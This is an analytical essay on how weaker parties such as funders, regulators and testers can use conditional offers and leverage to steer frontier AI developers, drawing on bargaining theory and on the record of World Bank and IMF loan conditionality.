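# How funders, regulators and partners can steer a stronger party that may refuse, and what this means for frontier AI developers

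## How a conditional offer works when the other side can say no

Conditionality means making a benefit depend on the recipient doing something specified. A development bank may lend only to a government that reforms its budget, and a large customer may sign only with a supplier that accepts an audit. In both cases the outsider relies on leverage, the ability to change another party's conduct by giving or withholding something that party values. A bank clearly has leverage over a household that no other bank will serve. Leverage is much harder to exercise when the recipient is richer than the outsider and free to turn the offer down.

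Most people who want to influence the development of artificial intelligence (AI) are in that harder position. The most capable general-purpose AI models are trained by a handful of companies, usually called frontier AI developers, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The outsiders who try to shape their conduct include foundations, investors, public prosecutors, government buyers, regulators, independent testers, insurers and business customers. Some hold consent power, the right to block or delay a step that the stronger party wants to take. The others can offer only money, business or expertise, which the developer may not need.

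Frontier AI developers have access to far more money than a philanthropic grant can offer. Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026 (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, August 2026). A run rate projects recent revenue over a full year, so this is not money already booked. In September, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March (*OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation*). A grant of $30 million, which is large for philanthropy, equals one-thousandth of $30 billion, or about four hours of Anthropic's revenue at the July rate.

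A small firm that makes the only part of its kind can still get a customer a thousand times larger to accept its terms, so size alone does not decide who gives way. The forms a refusal can take help show when a small outsider can do this.

### Five ways to refuse

A recipient that dislikes a condition can decline the offer. *Overcoming Power Asymmetry in Humanitarian Negotiations with Armed Groups* (Clements, 2018) describes how aid agencies bargain from the weaker position with armed groups for access to civilians. In Angola, the rebel movement UNITA demanded half of all relief supplies, although need was far greater in government-held areas. This conflicted with the agencies' rule of giving according to need, and the talks eventually broke down.

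A recipient can also accept the condition and then not perform, which is harder to see than a refusal. In 1993 the leaders of the main armed groups in Bosnia signed a formal agreement to let relief through, but it had little effect on local commanders and, as Clements notes, even less on the men at the checkpoints. This can happen even when leaders sign in good faith, because they often have weak control over the people who would have to act. Something similar can happen in a large company when executives make a commitment but the product teams keep their release schedule.

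Formal compliance is harder for the outsider to deal with, because it looks like success. The recipient adopts a rule, signs a document or sets up a body, whether or not its conduct changes. A developer might publish a safety policy with thresholds so high that no model will reach them, or appoint an advisory board and send it no documents.

The company can also go to another supplier. In bargaining theory, a party's outside option is the best it can do if it rejects the offer. For a company with many willing investors, that option is often nearly as good as the offer itself. The company may leave without a quarrel or an announcement, and the outsider may never learn that its condition was the reason.

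Finally, the recipient can retaliate. Aid agencies face an extreme version of this risk because the armed groups they negotiate with usually control the safety of agency staff, so aggressive bargaining or a sudden withdrawal can put people in danger. A developer can retaliate in milder ways, such as ending a tester's access, dropping a contractor or lobbying against a regulator. The outsider has to weigh even a small chance of retaliation when deciding whether to press the condition.

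### The compliance inequality

A short calculation captures most of what follows. Suppose an outsider offers a reward for some act and perhaps threatens a penalty for leaving the act undone. The recipient's decision then depends on these quantities:

- B is the value of the reward to the recipient above its best substitute.
- p is the chance of getting the reward with compliance, and q the chance of getting it without.
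- L is the size of the penalty, s the chance of suffering it without compliance, and t the chance of suffering it with compliance.
- C is the cost of complying.

A recipient that complies can expect pB − tL − C. A recipient that does not comply can expect qB − sL. Compliance is the better choice when the former is at least as large as the latter, and rearranging the terms gives:

(p − q)B + (s − t)L ≥ C

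The chances are the recipient's own beliefs, which may be wrong. The incentive depends on the difference between them. If a reward arrives in any case, p equals q and the reward gives the recipient no reason to comply, however generous it is. If a critic attacks a company just as fiercely after it improves, s equals t and the attacks give it no reason to improve. Scholars of European Union enlargement use a closely related calculation called the external incentives model.

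Suppose a funder makes a conditional offer of $30 million, the sum a foundation once granted to OpenAI. A rival funder offers $25 million without conditions, the rival's offer stays open, and the recipient can take only one of the two. The conditional offer is then worth only $5 million more than the alternative, so B = 5. The recipient thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of getting the money if it complies and a 50 per cent chance if it does not, because it suspects the funder will pay anyway. There is no penalty, so the left side is (0.9 − 0.5) × 5 = 2. The $30 million offer can therefore induce only acts that cost the recipient $2 million or less.

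Changing one term at a time shows where the leverage lies.

| Change from the base case | Calculation ($ million) | Costliest act the offer buys |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 × 5 | $2 million |
| Payment after compliance becomes certain (p = 1) | 0.5 × 5 | $2.5 million |
| Payment without compliance becomes unlikely (q = 0.1) | 0.8 × 5 | $4 million |
| The rival raises its offer to $29 million | 0.4 × 1 | $0.4 million |
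| The rival matches the full $30 million | 0.4 × 0 | Nothing |
| The rival withdraws and no other funder appears | 0.4 × 30 | $12 million |
| The outsider doubles its own offer to $60 million | 0.4 × 35 | $14 million |
| The outsider adds a $10 million penalty (s = 0.3, t = 0.1) | 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 | $4 million |

The rival's conduct matters more than anything the outsider does to improve its own credibility. Even a funder whose word nobody doubts (p = 1, q = 0) could get only $5 million of compliance in this example, because the recipient can fall back on the $25 million. Doubling the grant adds $12 million of leverage, but the funder must commit another $30 million.

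The value of B also depends heavily on the assumption that the recipient can take only one grant. If it could take both, the rival's money would not be a substitute, and B would be the full $30 million. Whether two sources compete or add up depends on the facts of each case. A company selling a fixed number of shares to a queue of investors can replace any one of them, but a company that needs every available dollar cannot.

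The recipient's wealth matters mainly through its effect on C. At a run rate of $65 billion, a measure that reduces sales by 0.01 per cent costs $6.5 million a year. The $2 million in the base case would cover a loss of about 0.003 per cent. Small outsiders can therefore hope to pay a large developer to do something that costs it little, such as publishing a document it has already written, but they cannot hope to get a product delayed with money alone.

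Neither side knows all these numbers, and each knows least about the other's. *Threats and Promises* (Eaton and Engers, 1994), a theoretical paper on governments that try to influence conduct beyond their borders, argues that with perfect information either rewards or penalties could lead to an efficient outcome. When the parties have incomplete information about each other's costs and benefits, both can be costly, to the outsider and overall. The outsider's offer fails if it underestimates C, and it pays too much if it overestimates C.

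The inequality also compares compliance only with open refusal, but a recipient can sometimes gain more than it would from either by complying only on paper. Suppose the real act costs $1.5 million, which is within the limit in the base case, while paper compliance costs $0.2 million and earns the reward 80 per cent of the time because the funder cannot easily tell the difference. Refusing is worth 0.5 × 5, or $2.5 million. Real compliance is worth 4.5 − 1.5, or $3 million. Paper compliance is worth 4 − 0.2, or $3.8 million, so a recipient that cares only about the money will choose it. To make the real act worth more, the funder would have to inspect well enough that paper compliance earned the reward less than 64 per cent of the time. A larger reward would also help, but only if the funder can sometimes tell the two apart.

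### Whether the outsider would really withhold

The value of q depends on what the outsider would do after a refusal. A threat to withhold the benefit is credible when the recipient has good reason to believe it will not get the benefit if it ignores the condition. This requires that withholding not hurt the outsider more than giving in would.

Suppose the foundation in the example thinks the recipient's project would do $26 million worth of good even if the recipient ignored the condition, and that the next best use of its $30 million would do only $22 million worth. By its own estimate, the foundation would do $4 million less good by walking away. It will therefore pay unless giving in would do more than $4 million worth of damage to its standing with future recipients. A recipient that works this out will raise its estimate of q until it is close to p, and the condition will then give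 it little reason to comply, even though no one has broken a promise. This temptation to pay anyway is a familiar problem in the policy loans of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund.

The aid agencies that Clements describes face the same problem. They exist to reach civilians, so withdrawing from the talks defeats their own purpose, and the armed groups can see this. As civilians' needs grow, headquarters and the press also push the negotiators to accept terms they would have rejected at the start. People who care most about an outcome are often poorly placed to threaten to abandon it, and this applies with some force to funders and researchers who believe that a developer's safety work is vital.

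The order of events can make it easier to withhold a benefit. With an advance condition, the recipient must act before receiving the benefit, so the outsider can withhold it by doing nothing. With a later condition, the recipient gets the benefit in exchange for a promise, and the outsider can then withhold only what it has yet to give. However, advance conditions shift the risk to the recipient. If the recipient doubts that the outsider will deliver, p falls, and so does the left side of the inequality.

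### Promises and threats

A dollar of reward and a dollar of penalty have the same effect in the inequality. *Carrots vs. Sticks*, Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest's survey of the law and economics of incentives, starts by observing that a $100 reward for compliance and a $100 punishment for violation can, on the face of it, produce the same change in behaviour. But they differ in what they cost the person who uses them.

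*The Power of Positive Sanctions* (David Baldwin, 1971) explains that a promiser has to pay when the other side complies, whereas a threatener has to carry out the threat or lose face when the other side defies it. Suppose an outsider could promise a reward that would cost it $30 million or threaten a lawsuit that would cost it $30 million to pursue. If the chance of compliance is 80 per cent, the promise has an expected cost of $24 million and the threat one of $6 million. If the chance is 20 per cent, the figures are reversed.

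An outsider that is unlikely to succeed therefore has more reason to offer an inducement, a benefit in return for conduct, than to threaten. A threat takes little to back up when the target would probably do the right thing anyway. Governments can enforce the criminal law with punishment because most people obey it, and paying everyone who obeys would cost far more than punishing the few who do not. This limits the use of threats for a small outsider facing a large developer, because the demands it has the means to back with threats are mostly ones the developer was already likely to meet.

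Whether a benefit counts as a reward also depends on what the recipient already expected. In Baldwin's example, a $100 bonus is no reward to a man who was expecting $200. Recipients come to count on benefits that recur. A developer that has received the same research funding or government contract for several years will therefore take a new condition on its renewal as a threat, even if the payment is unchanged.

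Baldwin gives several reasons besides cost for caution about threats. Targets resist being threatened whether or not they object to the demand, and their resentment affects other dealings between the parties, including in later years. Threats also require more surveillance than rewards do, because a target that can avoid detection has no reason to comply. A party hoping for a reward has some reason to offer proof that it complied. But it may falsify the proof, so rewards reduce the need for inspection without removing it.

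Inducements can encourage resistance, a weakness that threats largely lack. If a funder is known for buying off opponents, others have a motive to oppose it. Likewise, an AI developer that knows someone may pay for a safety practice has a reason to hold back one it would otherwise have adopted for free.

Baldwin presented these claims as hypotheses drawn from deduction, other disciplines and intuition, and said he had gathered no systematic evidence for them. His claim that recipients react differently to carrots and sticks is open to dispute. The sociologist Pamela Oliver's *Selective Incentives* (1980) treats the two as similar in their effect on the recipient's decision and fundamentally different only for the supplier. The argument about costs holds on either view, since it is close to arithmetic.

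### Dependence, and power over a single issue

The term B has a longer history in sociology, where it is called dependence. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to calling a person or group powerful without saying over whom. He treated power as a property of the relation between two parties, in which one party's power over the other equals the other's dependence on it. A party's dependence rises with how much it wants the things the other controls, and falls as those things become available elsewhere. A home builder depends more on a lender the more he wants to build and the fewer other lenders there are.

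B, the reward's value above the best substitute, already includes both parts of the definition. Emerson also derived four moves a weaker party can make to improve its position, and they act on different terms of the inequality. The weaker party can care less about what the stronger one provides, or it can find other sources for it. Either makes it easier to walk away, which lowers q. It can also make the stronger party value the relation more, often by conferring status, which requires little of the giver and which many recipients prize. Or it can cut off the stronger party's alternatives by forming a coalition with others in the same position. These last two moves raise B directly.

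The same logic suggests that leverage fades with use. In Emerson's account, an unbalanced relation tempts the party with the advantage to exploit it, which prompts the other side to look for a way out. A developer that has once had to accept unwelcome terms from a sole supplier has a strong reason to find a second supplier before the next negotiation.

Scholars of diplomacy reached a similar view by studying cases in which weak states did better than their military strength would suggest. Habeeb (1988), in *Power and Tactics in International Negotiation*, argued that equating power with military capability is misleading. In his account, the outcome depends on how committed each side is to a settlement, how far each can get the result it wants on its own, and how many workable alternatives each has to continuing the talks. He distinguishes aggregate structural power, which is an actor's total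 resources, from issue-specific structural power, which is the resources that bear on the matter under negotiation. Clements applies this distinction to humanitarian bargaining.

The negotiations over the Panama Canal are a standard example. *The Panama Canal Negotiations*, by Habeeb and Zartman, follows them from the Canal Zone riots of January 1964 to the 1977 treaty, in which the United States agreed to give up a canal it could easily have held by force. *Small State Foreign Policy* (2018) summarises studies which find that influential small states concentrate on the few issues that matter most to them and build up power there, often with the help of coalitions.

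An outsider's total resources are therefore a poor guide to its influence over an AI developer. A testing group with a few dozen staff may have more influence over one technical judgement than a fund that holds billions in shares, provided the developer needs that judgement and cannot get it elsewhere. It also helps to ask for things the developer does not mind giving. An LSE analysis of bargaining in the European Union found that both powerful and weak states were highly likely to make concessions when the two sides wanted to win on different issues, and very unlikely to when both wanted to win on the same one. In the inequality, requests the developer does not mind granting have a low C, and they can still be worth a good deal to the outsider. Such requests are not always available, because sometimes the two sides want opposite things on the same issue, as when the outsider wants a slower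 release and the developer wants a faster one.

### Leaving, complaining and working through others

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways that customers or members of a declining organisation can respond. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it by complaint or proposal, which he called voice. A conditional offer combines the two, because the condition is a form of voice and the prospect of exit gives the other side a reason to consider it.

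However, an outsider can exit only once. An investor who has sold their shares or an adviser who has resigned may have sent a strong signal, but has nothing further to withhold. Those who stay keep their access and often their hope of influence, so they hesitate to use the threat of leaving. The developer can infer from their staying that they are unlikely to leave. A departure still has some value to other outsiders, since one funder leaving may lower the developer's estimate of q for the rest.

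Outsiders that have nothing the developer wants can look for a third party that does. *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two ways of governing through a third party. In delegation, a principal grants authority to an agent under a contract and can take it back, as when a state hires a private security firm. In orchestration, the orchestrator has no such authority. It looks for an intermediary that already shares its goals and tries to steer it gently with money, guidance or public endorsement. For example, a foundation might support an independent standards body, which then persuades companies to adopt its standard.

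Intermediaries can supply several of the missing terms. An expert monitor is harder to fool with compliance that exists only on paper, which widens the gap between p and q. A body with legal powers can impose a penalty that its supporters could not. The target may also find an intermediary more acceptable. For example, a state may accept a condition from an international lender that it would reject from a former colonial ruler.

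This can go wrong in two main ways. Under delegation, the agent may be capable but unwilling, and if it does crucial work that nobody else can do as well, the principal's threat to dismiss it loses credibility. Under orchestration, the intermediary tends to be willing but incapable, because the orchestrator has to choose allies for their goals and accept whatever skills they have. Abbott and colleagues give the example of multi-ethnic organisations in post-war Kosovo. Foreign donors supported them because they refused to take sides, and both sides despised them for the same reason. In later work collected in *The Spectrum of International Institutions*, Abbott and Snidal call the trade-off between an intermediary's competence and control over it the "Governor's Dilemma".

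A donor who helps build up an organisation to influence a third party also faces a risk if the effort succeeds, because some years later the organisation may no longer need the donor. From the 1990s, for example, European governments helped their domestic banks grow into national champions. The larger banks then depended less on their home markets, and in the early 2010s many lobbied to move supervision to the European level, against the governments that had supported them.

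### Rivals, coalitions and the price of going first

So far C has been a fixed number, but for a company in a race, much of it depends on what competitors do. A developer that spends an extra month testing a model pays for the testing and also loses customers to any rival that releases in the meantime. A simple way to write this is C = c + uD, where c is the direct cost, D is the business the company would lose if every rival were free of the condition, and u is the share of rivals that are free of it.

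Suppose the direct cost is $1 million and the potential loss is $10 million. Compliance then costs $11 million if no rival accepts the condition, $6 million if half of them do, and $1 million if all of them do. The base-case offer can secure acts costing up to $2 million, so the same offer would fail in the first two cases and succeed in the third. The straight-line formula is a simplification, because in a market with few leaders, one strong competitor outside the agreement can take most of the business. For some practices, competition lowers C because customers prefer a supplier that follows them, but then the developer has its own reasons to adopt them.

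An outsider can respond by approaching all the developers at once, or by making each commitment depend on the others. The choice between rewards and penalties then depends on how many developers must cooperate. According to Oliver's later paper *Rewards and Punishments* (1984), rewards are more efficient when only a few members of a group need to cooperate, and penalties when nearly everyone must. An arts fund that needs gifts from 5 per cent of the population can reward donors by printing their names in a programme, while a strike needs almost every worker, so punishing strike-breakers works better. Similarly, a grant suits a safety practice that is useful even if only one developer adopts it, while a law is better for one that works only if every developer does.

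Coordination among the outsiders changes the other side of the inequality by raising B. In the worked example, B was small because a rival funder was offering $25 million without conditions. If that funder adopts the same condition, the recipient's best unconditional alternative might drop to $10 million. B then rises from 5 to 20, and at the same credibility the offer can secure acts costing up to $8 million instead of $2 million. Emerson described labour unions as this kind of coalition, in which weak parties join together to face a strong one.

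Such coalitions are fragile because B is limited by the best remaining substitute. If one large enough funder declines to join, the recipient is in the same position as before the coalition formed. That funder may also gain by staying out, since it gets the deal that the others made harder to obtain. The incentive to stay out is stronger when the developer is a more attractive investment or business partner.

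### Why an accepted condition does not prove influence

A developer that accepts a condition and carries it out might have done the same without the outsider's offer or threat. The inequality holds even when the left side is zero, provided that C is zero or less. For example, a company that expects to gain from publishing its test results will publish them with or without a grant. The outsider's influence therefore depends on how the developer's conduct differs from what it would have done otherwise. Emerson included this point in his definition of power. He held that power is visible only when a demand conflicts with what the other party wants, and that any measure of it must refer to a change in conduct that the demand caused.

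That change is difficult to observe, because nobody sees the same company in the same month both with and without the offer. The political scientist Robert Dahl, who also defined power by such a comparison, warned in *The Concept of Power* (1957) that a formal definition assumes observations that may not often be possible.

The visible record of bargains is also skewed. Outsiders tend to ask for what they think they can get, and recipients tend to agree to what is easy, so a large share of accepted conditions will be things that would have happened anyway. Baldwin similarly argues that threats are most attractive where compliance was already likely. He adds that a successful threat is harder to observe than a successful promise, because the threat never has to be carried out, while the promised reward has to be delivered. Counting visible bargains may therefore overstate some kinds of influence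 and miss others.

Paying companies to do what they already planned to do can greatly reduce value for money. Suppose an outsider offers ten companies $30 million each to adopt a practice, and eight accept and adopt it. If six of the eight had planned to do so anyway, the outsider has paid $240 million to change the conduct of two companies, or $120 million for each, although the programme would appear to have a success rate of 80 per cent.

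A company's written plans from before the offer can help show whether the offer changed its behavior. The conduct of similar companies that received no offer can help too, but developers watch and copy one another, so the companies being compared are rarely independent. If the practice lapses once the benefit ends, that also suggests the offer had an effect. Open resistance suggests that the condition was a burden, but a skilled negotiator will also complain about a condition that is no burden. Even if a company already intended to act, the outsider may have led it to act a year earlier or more thoroughly.

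The whole argument comes down to six questions about any attempt to steer a stronger party:

1. What did the outsider hold that the stronger party valued?
2. Was there a substitute, and how close did it come to the original?
3. Would the outsider really have withheld the benefit, given what withholding would have cost it?
4. What did compliance cost the stronger party, including any ground lost to rivals?
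5. Could the outsider see whether conduct had changed, as opposed to documents?
6. What would the stronger party have done anyway?

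## World Bank and IMF loans with policy conditions

The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) lend to governments in economic trouble and ask for reforms in return. There is a long, well-documented record of borrowers accepting the conditions and then ignoring them. The lenders have far more money, but the borrower is the stronger party when it comes to the reforms, because it is a sovereign government and only it can pass its budget, sell its state companies or cut its payroll.

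World Bank borrowers failed to meet many of their loan conditions, even though the lenders seemed to be in a strong position. The IMF at first made its loans depend on smaller budget and current account deficits. In the 1980s the World Bank added structural adjustment loans, which also called for privatisation and public sector reform. National aid agencies then began to pay only governments that were "on track" with both institutions, so a government that defied one lender could lose money from several. Many governments could hardly afford that. *Company influence on foreign aid disbursement* (Villanger 2003), a game-theoretic study of why aid conditions fail, reports that in fifty of the most aid-dependent countries, aid equalled more than half of central government spending on average between 1975 and 1995. It also cites a 1992 World Bank finding that borrowers had complied with only half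 of the Bank's conditions, while the Bank had released nearly all the money.

### From negotiation to payment

A policy loan starts with a list of reforms that the lender's officials negotiate with the borrowing government. *Are “New” Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?* (Hernandez 2015) describes the World Bank's process. Some reforms are prior actions, which the government must complete before the Bank's board approves the loan. If the Bank pays in instalments, called tranches, it may require other reforms before a later tranche. If the government has not completed one of these, the Bank can pay that tranche only if the board waives the condition. The list may also include benchmarks, which mark progress, but missing one does not necessarily stop payment.

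Suppose the Bank lends $300 million in three equal tranches. The government passes a budget law as a prior action and receives the first $100 million. The second tranche depends on the sale of a state company, and the sale stalls. The Bank can wait, waive the condition or cancel the rest of the loan. Waiting is the usual first response, but it becomes harder every month if the government has already budgeted for the money.

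Many loan conditions require the borrower to produce a document, such as a law or a code. *Negotiating over Transparency*, McLean's study of World Bank lending between 2004 and 2017, gives two examples. A 2005 loan to Romania required parliament to approve amendments to the bankruptcy law, and another loan required the borrower to adopt a budget transparency code and submit it to the national assembly. A lender can easily check whether a parliament has passed a law, but it is much harder to check whether the courts apply it. A borrower can therefore meet such conditions formally without changing what it does in practice.

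The lists of conditions also became very long. In Hernandez's data, the average number of conditions on a World Bank loan to an African country rose from 6.5 in 1980 to 36.5 in 1988, then fell to 7.6 in 2013. A $150 million loan to Algeria in 1995 had 77. A government that misses ten of 77 conditions can argue, with some justification, that it has met the other 67 and deserves to be paid.

### Ghana, 1992

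In 1992 the World Bank had to decide whether to release a tranche of a loan to Ghana, whose government had refused to carry out the loan's conditions. Ravi Kanbur, then the Bank's representative in Ghana, later described the weeks before the decision in a passage that Villanger reprints. Ghanaian and foreign business people kept coming to him to argue for payment. Some feared that a cut-off would damage the wider economy. Others had contracts with the government, which was unlikely to pay them on time unless it got the money from the Bank and other donors.

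Other people's projects were slowing down because many aid agreements require the government to contribute its own money in a fixed proportion to the donor's, and the government's share was not available. Kanbur wrote that he came under pressure to release the tranche "with minimal attention to conditionality", and the Bank eventually released it.

The Bank had money that Ghana badly needed, and it could see that the government had not met the conditions, but withholding the money would have had consequences the Bank could not accept. Kanbur called this puzzle "the weakness of strength". When a large part of an economy depends on a loan, the borrower has a strong reason to want it, but suspending it also hurts many other people, including the lender's friends and other donors. They will ask the lender to give way, because the government has already refused.

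This is one participant's account, and it does not show that the government organised the pressure. Villanger points out that outsiders would struggle to tell, because a government that stops paying its contractors may be using them to apply pressure or may simply have no cash.

### The Samaritan's dilemma

Besides pressure from companies, a donor may give in and pay because it cares about the people who would suffer otherwise. Economists call this the Samaritan's dilemma, and Jakob Svensson applied it to aid in *When Is Foreign Aid Policy Credible?* (2000). In his model, as Villanger summarises it, both sides agree that reform would make the recipient better off, and the recipient would carry out some of it even without a donor. But the donor gives more aid the poorer the country is, so a government that reduces poverty through costly reforms loses aid and has less reason to reform.

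Suppose a country needs $500 million a year for basic services. Its government can raise $300 million without a tax reform and $360 million with one, but would give up as much as $20 million to avoid the political damage of the reform.

| What the donor does | Services without reform ($ million) | Services with reform ($ million) | Government's net gain from reform ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
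| Gives nothing in either case | 300 | 360 | +40 |
| Fills the whole gap in either case | 500 | 500 | −20 |
| Fills half the gap in either case | 400 | 430 | +10 |
| Fills the gap only after reform, and the government believes it | 300 | 500 | +180 |

The government reforms when there is no donor but not when there is a generous one, because every extra dollar of tax then reduces aid by a dollar. The donor would prefer the last row, where the threat of getting no aid makes reform very attractive. But if the government refuses, people go without $200 million of services they need. A donor that cares about those people will then prefer to pay. The government knows this in advance, so it does not reform, and the outcome is the same as in the second row.

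The donor faces a dilemma because its preferences change over time. Before the government decides whether to reform, the donor wants to make aid conditional on reform, but afterwards it wants to help even if the government has refused. A donor that could bind itself at the start would get the reform and would never have to withhold aid from people who need it.

Some theoretical work gives more reason for hope. *Samaritans, Rotten Kids and Policy Conditionality* analyses aid as a contract and finds that conditions can survive when the donor can commit itself only weakly. It also finds that aid and reform may be inversely related across countries even where conditions work. In the example above, a donor that always fills the gap gives $140 million to a reformer and $200 million to a country that refuses. Evidence that better reformers receive less aid would therefore not prove that conditions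 had failed.

### When the borrower recruits the lender's friends

Villanger shows that conditions can fail even when the donor is willing to enforce them. In the model, the donor believes aid without reform is wasted, and the government dislikes the reform but would accept it to get the aid. If only these two were involved, conditionality would work because the donor would refuse to pay without reform.

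The model then adds a large company from the donor's country that wants to build a road for the government. The company also has business at home, and the donor wants to keep it there. The parties move in order:

1. The government decides whether to reform.
2. The donor decides whether to pay.
3. The company decides whether to keep its new business in the donor's country or place it abroad.
4. The government decides whether to buy the road.

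The government would like to tell the company that it will get the contract only if it punishes a donor that refuses to pay. If the game is played only once, this threat isn't credible. The government wants the road and will buy it at the last step anyway, so the company has no reason to punish the donor by moving business. The donor can safely keep refusing to pay, so the government reforms.

The result changes when the situation repeats every year. The government can then offer the company a better price than the normal one, for as long as the company stands ready to punish the donor for withholding aid. Suppose the better price is worth an extra $3 million a year to the company, and that punishing the donor by moving some taxable business abroad for a year would cost it $5 million. If the company fails to punish the donor, it loses the extra $3 million every year from then on. Two years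 of that money are worth more than the cost of moving, so the company will carry out the punishment. If the donor minds losing the business more than wasting the aid, it will pay even without reform.

The company never has to act in this outcome, because the donor keeps paying. Anyone looking for evidence of pressure would see that the government did not reform, the donor paid and the company won a well-priced contract.

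The model requires a company big enough to matter to the donor and a government that can afford the premium. It fits a national aid agency better than the World Bank, which has no home industry to protect. For this reason, a companion paper, *Company interests and foreign aid policy* (Villanger, 2003), deals only with national donors, and it includes more than one. The government can then give contracts to companies from countries that do not enforce their conditions. Each donor that enforces its own conditions risks losing work to another donor's companies, which makes it hard for donors to maintain a common policy.

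Something similar happens in private lending. Villanger retells a former loan officer's account of an American bank that considered lending $10 million to a Philippine construction company with debts seven times its equity. The company planned to spend the money on equipment from an American manufacturer, a longtime client that kept large deposits at the bank. An executive of the manufacturer called to stress the deal's importance. Ten minutes later, the bank's president telephoned the loan officer to push the application forward, and the bank made the loan.

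Lending staff have their own reasons to keep paying. Kanbur (1999), in *A Framework For Thinking Through Reduced Aid Dependence in Africa*, writes that donor agencies reward staff for transferring money, provided that the accounts show it going to approved uses. The same incentives produce large numbers of separate projects. Mozambique's health ministry had 405 in the early 1990s, when total aid to the country was around 60 per cent or more of national income. A staff member who suspends a loan has to explain an unspent budget and damages their working relationship with the borrowing ministry, while the benefit to the lender's reputation is spread across the whole institution and many years.

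The lender's largest shareholders can also protect borrowers that ignore its conditions. The economist Christopher Kilby, whose work Hernandez reviews, found that borrowers that ignored World Bank conditions received less money only if they were not political allies of the United States. Other studies suggest that powerful members have little need to fight over the conditions when the Bank writes them, because they can protect a favoured borrower later, when the Bank is due to pay out the money.

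### What happened across many loans

Of 30 IMF programmes between 1974 and 1984, governments completed 14, fewer than half of them in their original form. The completion rate was 56 per cent for IMF programmes between 1992 and 1998, and about two-thirds for World Bank adjustment programmes between 1980 and 1995. These figures include governments that wanted the reforms anyway, so they are weak evidence of how much the loans influenced policy.

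Svensson later studied around 200 World Bank adjustment programmes and found, as Hernandez reports, that the Bank's decisions to pay did not depend on how much reform the government had carried out. In the compliance inequality, this means p was close to q, so the loans gave governments little reason to comply.

In *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (2000), David Dollar and Jakob Svensson studied some 220 reform programmes supported by the World Bank, using the judgement of the Bank's own evaluation department to measure success. They compared two groups of possible explanations. The first was domestic politics, such as whether the government had been elected and how long it had held power. The second was the lender's effort, such as the staff time spent preparing and supervising the programme and the number of conditions in it.

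Domestic politics predicted success fairly well. Elected governments did better, and long-serving leaders did worse. Lender effort did not help once the study accounted for the possibility that the Bank may put more staff on programmes already in trouble. This suggests that lenders can identify governments that are willing to reform but cannot create that willingness.

That conclusion may go too far. The Bank paid out almost regardless of compliance in these years, so the study mostly compares different amounts of effort behind a threat that borrowers had little reason to believe. It gives good evidence that more supervision and longer lists of conditions do not make an empty threat effective, but it cannot show what would have happened if the Bank had regularly refused to pay.

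Data on 68 countries from 1980 to 1999 suggest that loans changed policy in some places. Policy is measured here by the yearly change in the government's budget balance, excluding foreign grants, as a share of national income. On average, more aid from the World Bank and IMF had no clear effect on this measure, but the effect varied with how democratic the borrower was. In full democracies, a large increase in aid (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale) improved the balance by around five percentage points in the long run. In countries in the lower three-quarters of the democracy scale, which made up between 41 and 51 per cent of the sample, aid had no significant effect.

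One explanation is that the same dollar is worth more to an elected leader than to an autocrat. An autocrat who depends on a small group of supporters can satisfy them cheaply and save part of each year's aid for a crisis. An elected leader needs many more supporters and has to spend the money as it arrives, so a delayed payment can lose the leader votes. In this account, savings from past aid make it easier for the autocrat to refuse the lender's conditions, so the lender loses influence with every loan.

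The result held up after adjustments for ties with the United States, Britain and France, and for the possibility that lenders choose countries likely to reform. But it is based on the amount of aid and the state of the budget, not on whether a government met any particular condition, so it supports the idea of greater leverage over democracies only indirectly. There are also individual successes. Nicaragua signed agreements with the IMF and World Bank in 1991, and its budget deficit fell from 20 per cent of national output in 1990 to 8 per cent in 1996. Mauritius completed five IMF programmes and two World Bank programmes in the 1980s under a series of elected governments.

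### China as another place to borrow

Leverage also depends on whether the borrower can get the money elsewhere. During the Cold War, governments could hint to one superpower that they might turn to the other. Since about 2000, China has offered many of them another source of money, usually without demanding policy reform. It may, however, ask for natural resources as security or for contracts for Chinese companies.

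Angola is the standard example of a country refusing a conditional loan and taking money from another source. When its civil war ended in 2002, the IMF and the World Bank were planning to help pay for reconstruction if the government opened its markets, became more transparent and stopped using oil as security for short-term loans. Angola made little progress on transparency. China then offered a $2 billion oil-backed loan, repayable over 17 years at 1.5 percentage points above a standard bank rate. Angola accepted it and turned down the IMF and World Bank programme. Similarly, after President Mubarak fell in 2011, Egypt rejected an agreed $3 billion IMF and World Bank loan and accepted an unconditional $1 billion grant from Qatar and Saudi Arabia.

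Hernandez, who describes both cases, tests whether the World Bank responds to this competition by attaching fewer conditions to its loans. The data cover 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013, though the figures for Chinese aid start only in 2000 and are estimated from media reports. Hernandez compares the average number of conditions on a country's World Bank loans with the aid the country received from China and other donors the year before, controlling for factors such as its debt, income and growth.

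Countries that received more Chinese aid had fewer World Bank conditions, though the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The study estimates 16 per cent fewer conditions when Chinese aid is multiplied by about 2.7 (a one-unit rise in its logarithm). Its conclusion instead gives 15 per cent for each percentage point of Chinese aid, and the two figures cannot both be right. The effect also loses statistical significance in one version with fewer control variables, but regains it when the analysis includes several new donors at once.

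The effect of Chinese aid appeared only in low-income countries, although Hernandez had expected competition to help middle-income countries most because they have more bargaining power. Low-income countries received about 30 per cent more Chinese aid on average, so a poor country that interests a rival lender may have a better outside option than a richer one that does not.

McLean argues that a borrower's threat to switch to China gives it leverage only if the World Bank believes it could do so. Pakistan voted much like China in the United Nations and had 280 Chinese aid projects, so it could plausibly make this threat. Argentina could not, because it voted differently from China and had no Chinese projects approved before 2007. Across 807 World Bank projects, borrowers with closer ties to China accepted fewer conditions. The difference was clearest for conditions on public administration,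 which tend to make governments more transparent and can threaten leaders who want to avoid scrutiny. A country whose voting was one standard deviation less like China's accepted 1.1 more of these conditions. Projects that had any such conditions contained 2.1 on average.

McLean also cites work by Clarke and Dolan, however, which found that Chinese aid had no effect on how demanding World Bank conditions were. Countries that vote with the United States also get fewer conditions, so political friendship with either China or the United States seems to help. The number of conditions is a rough measure, because a minor change in procedure counts as much as the sale of a national airline.

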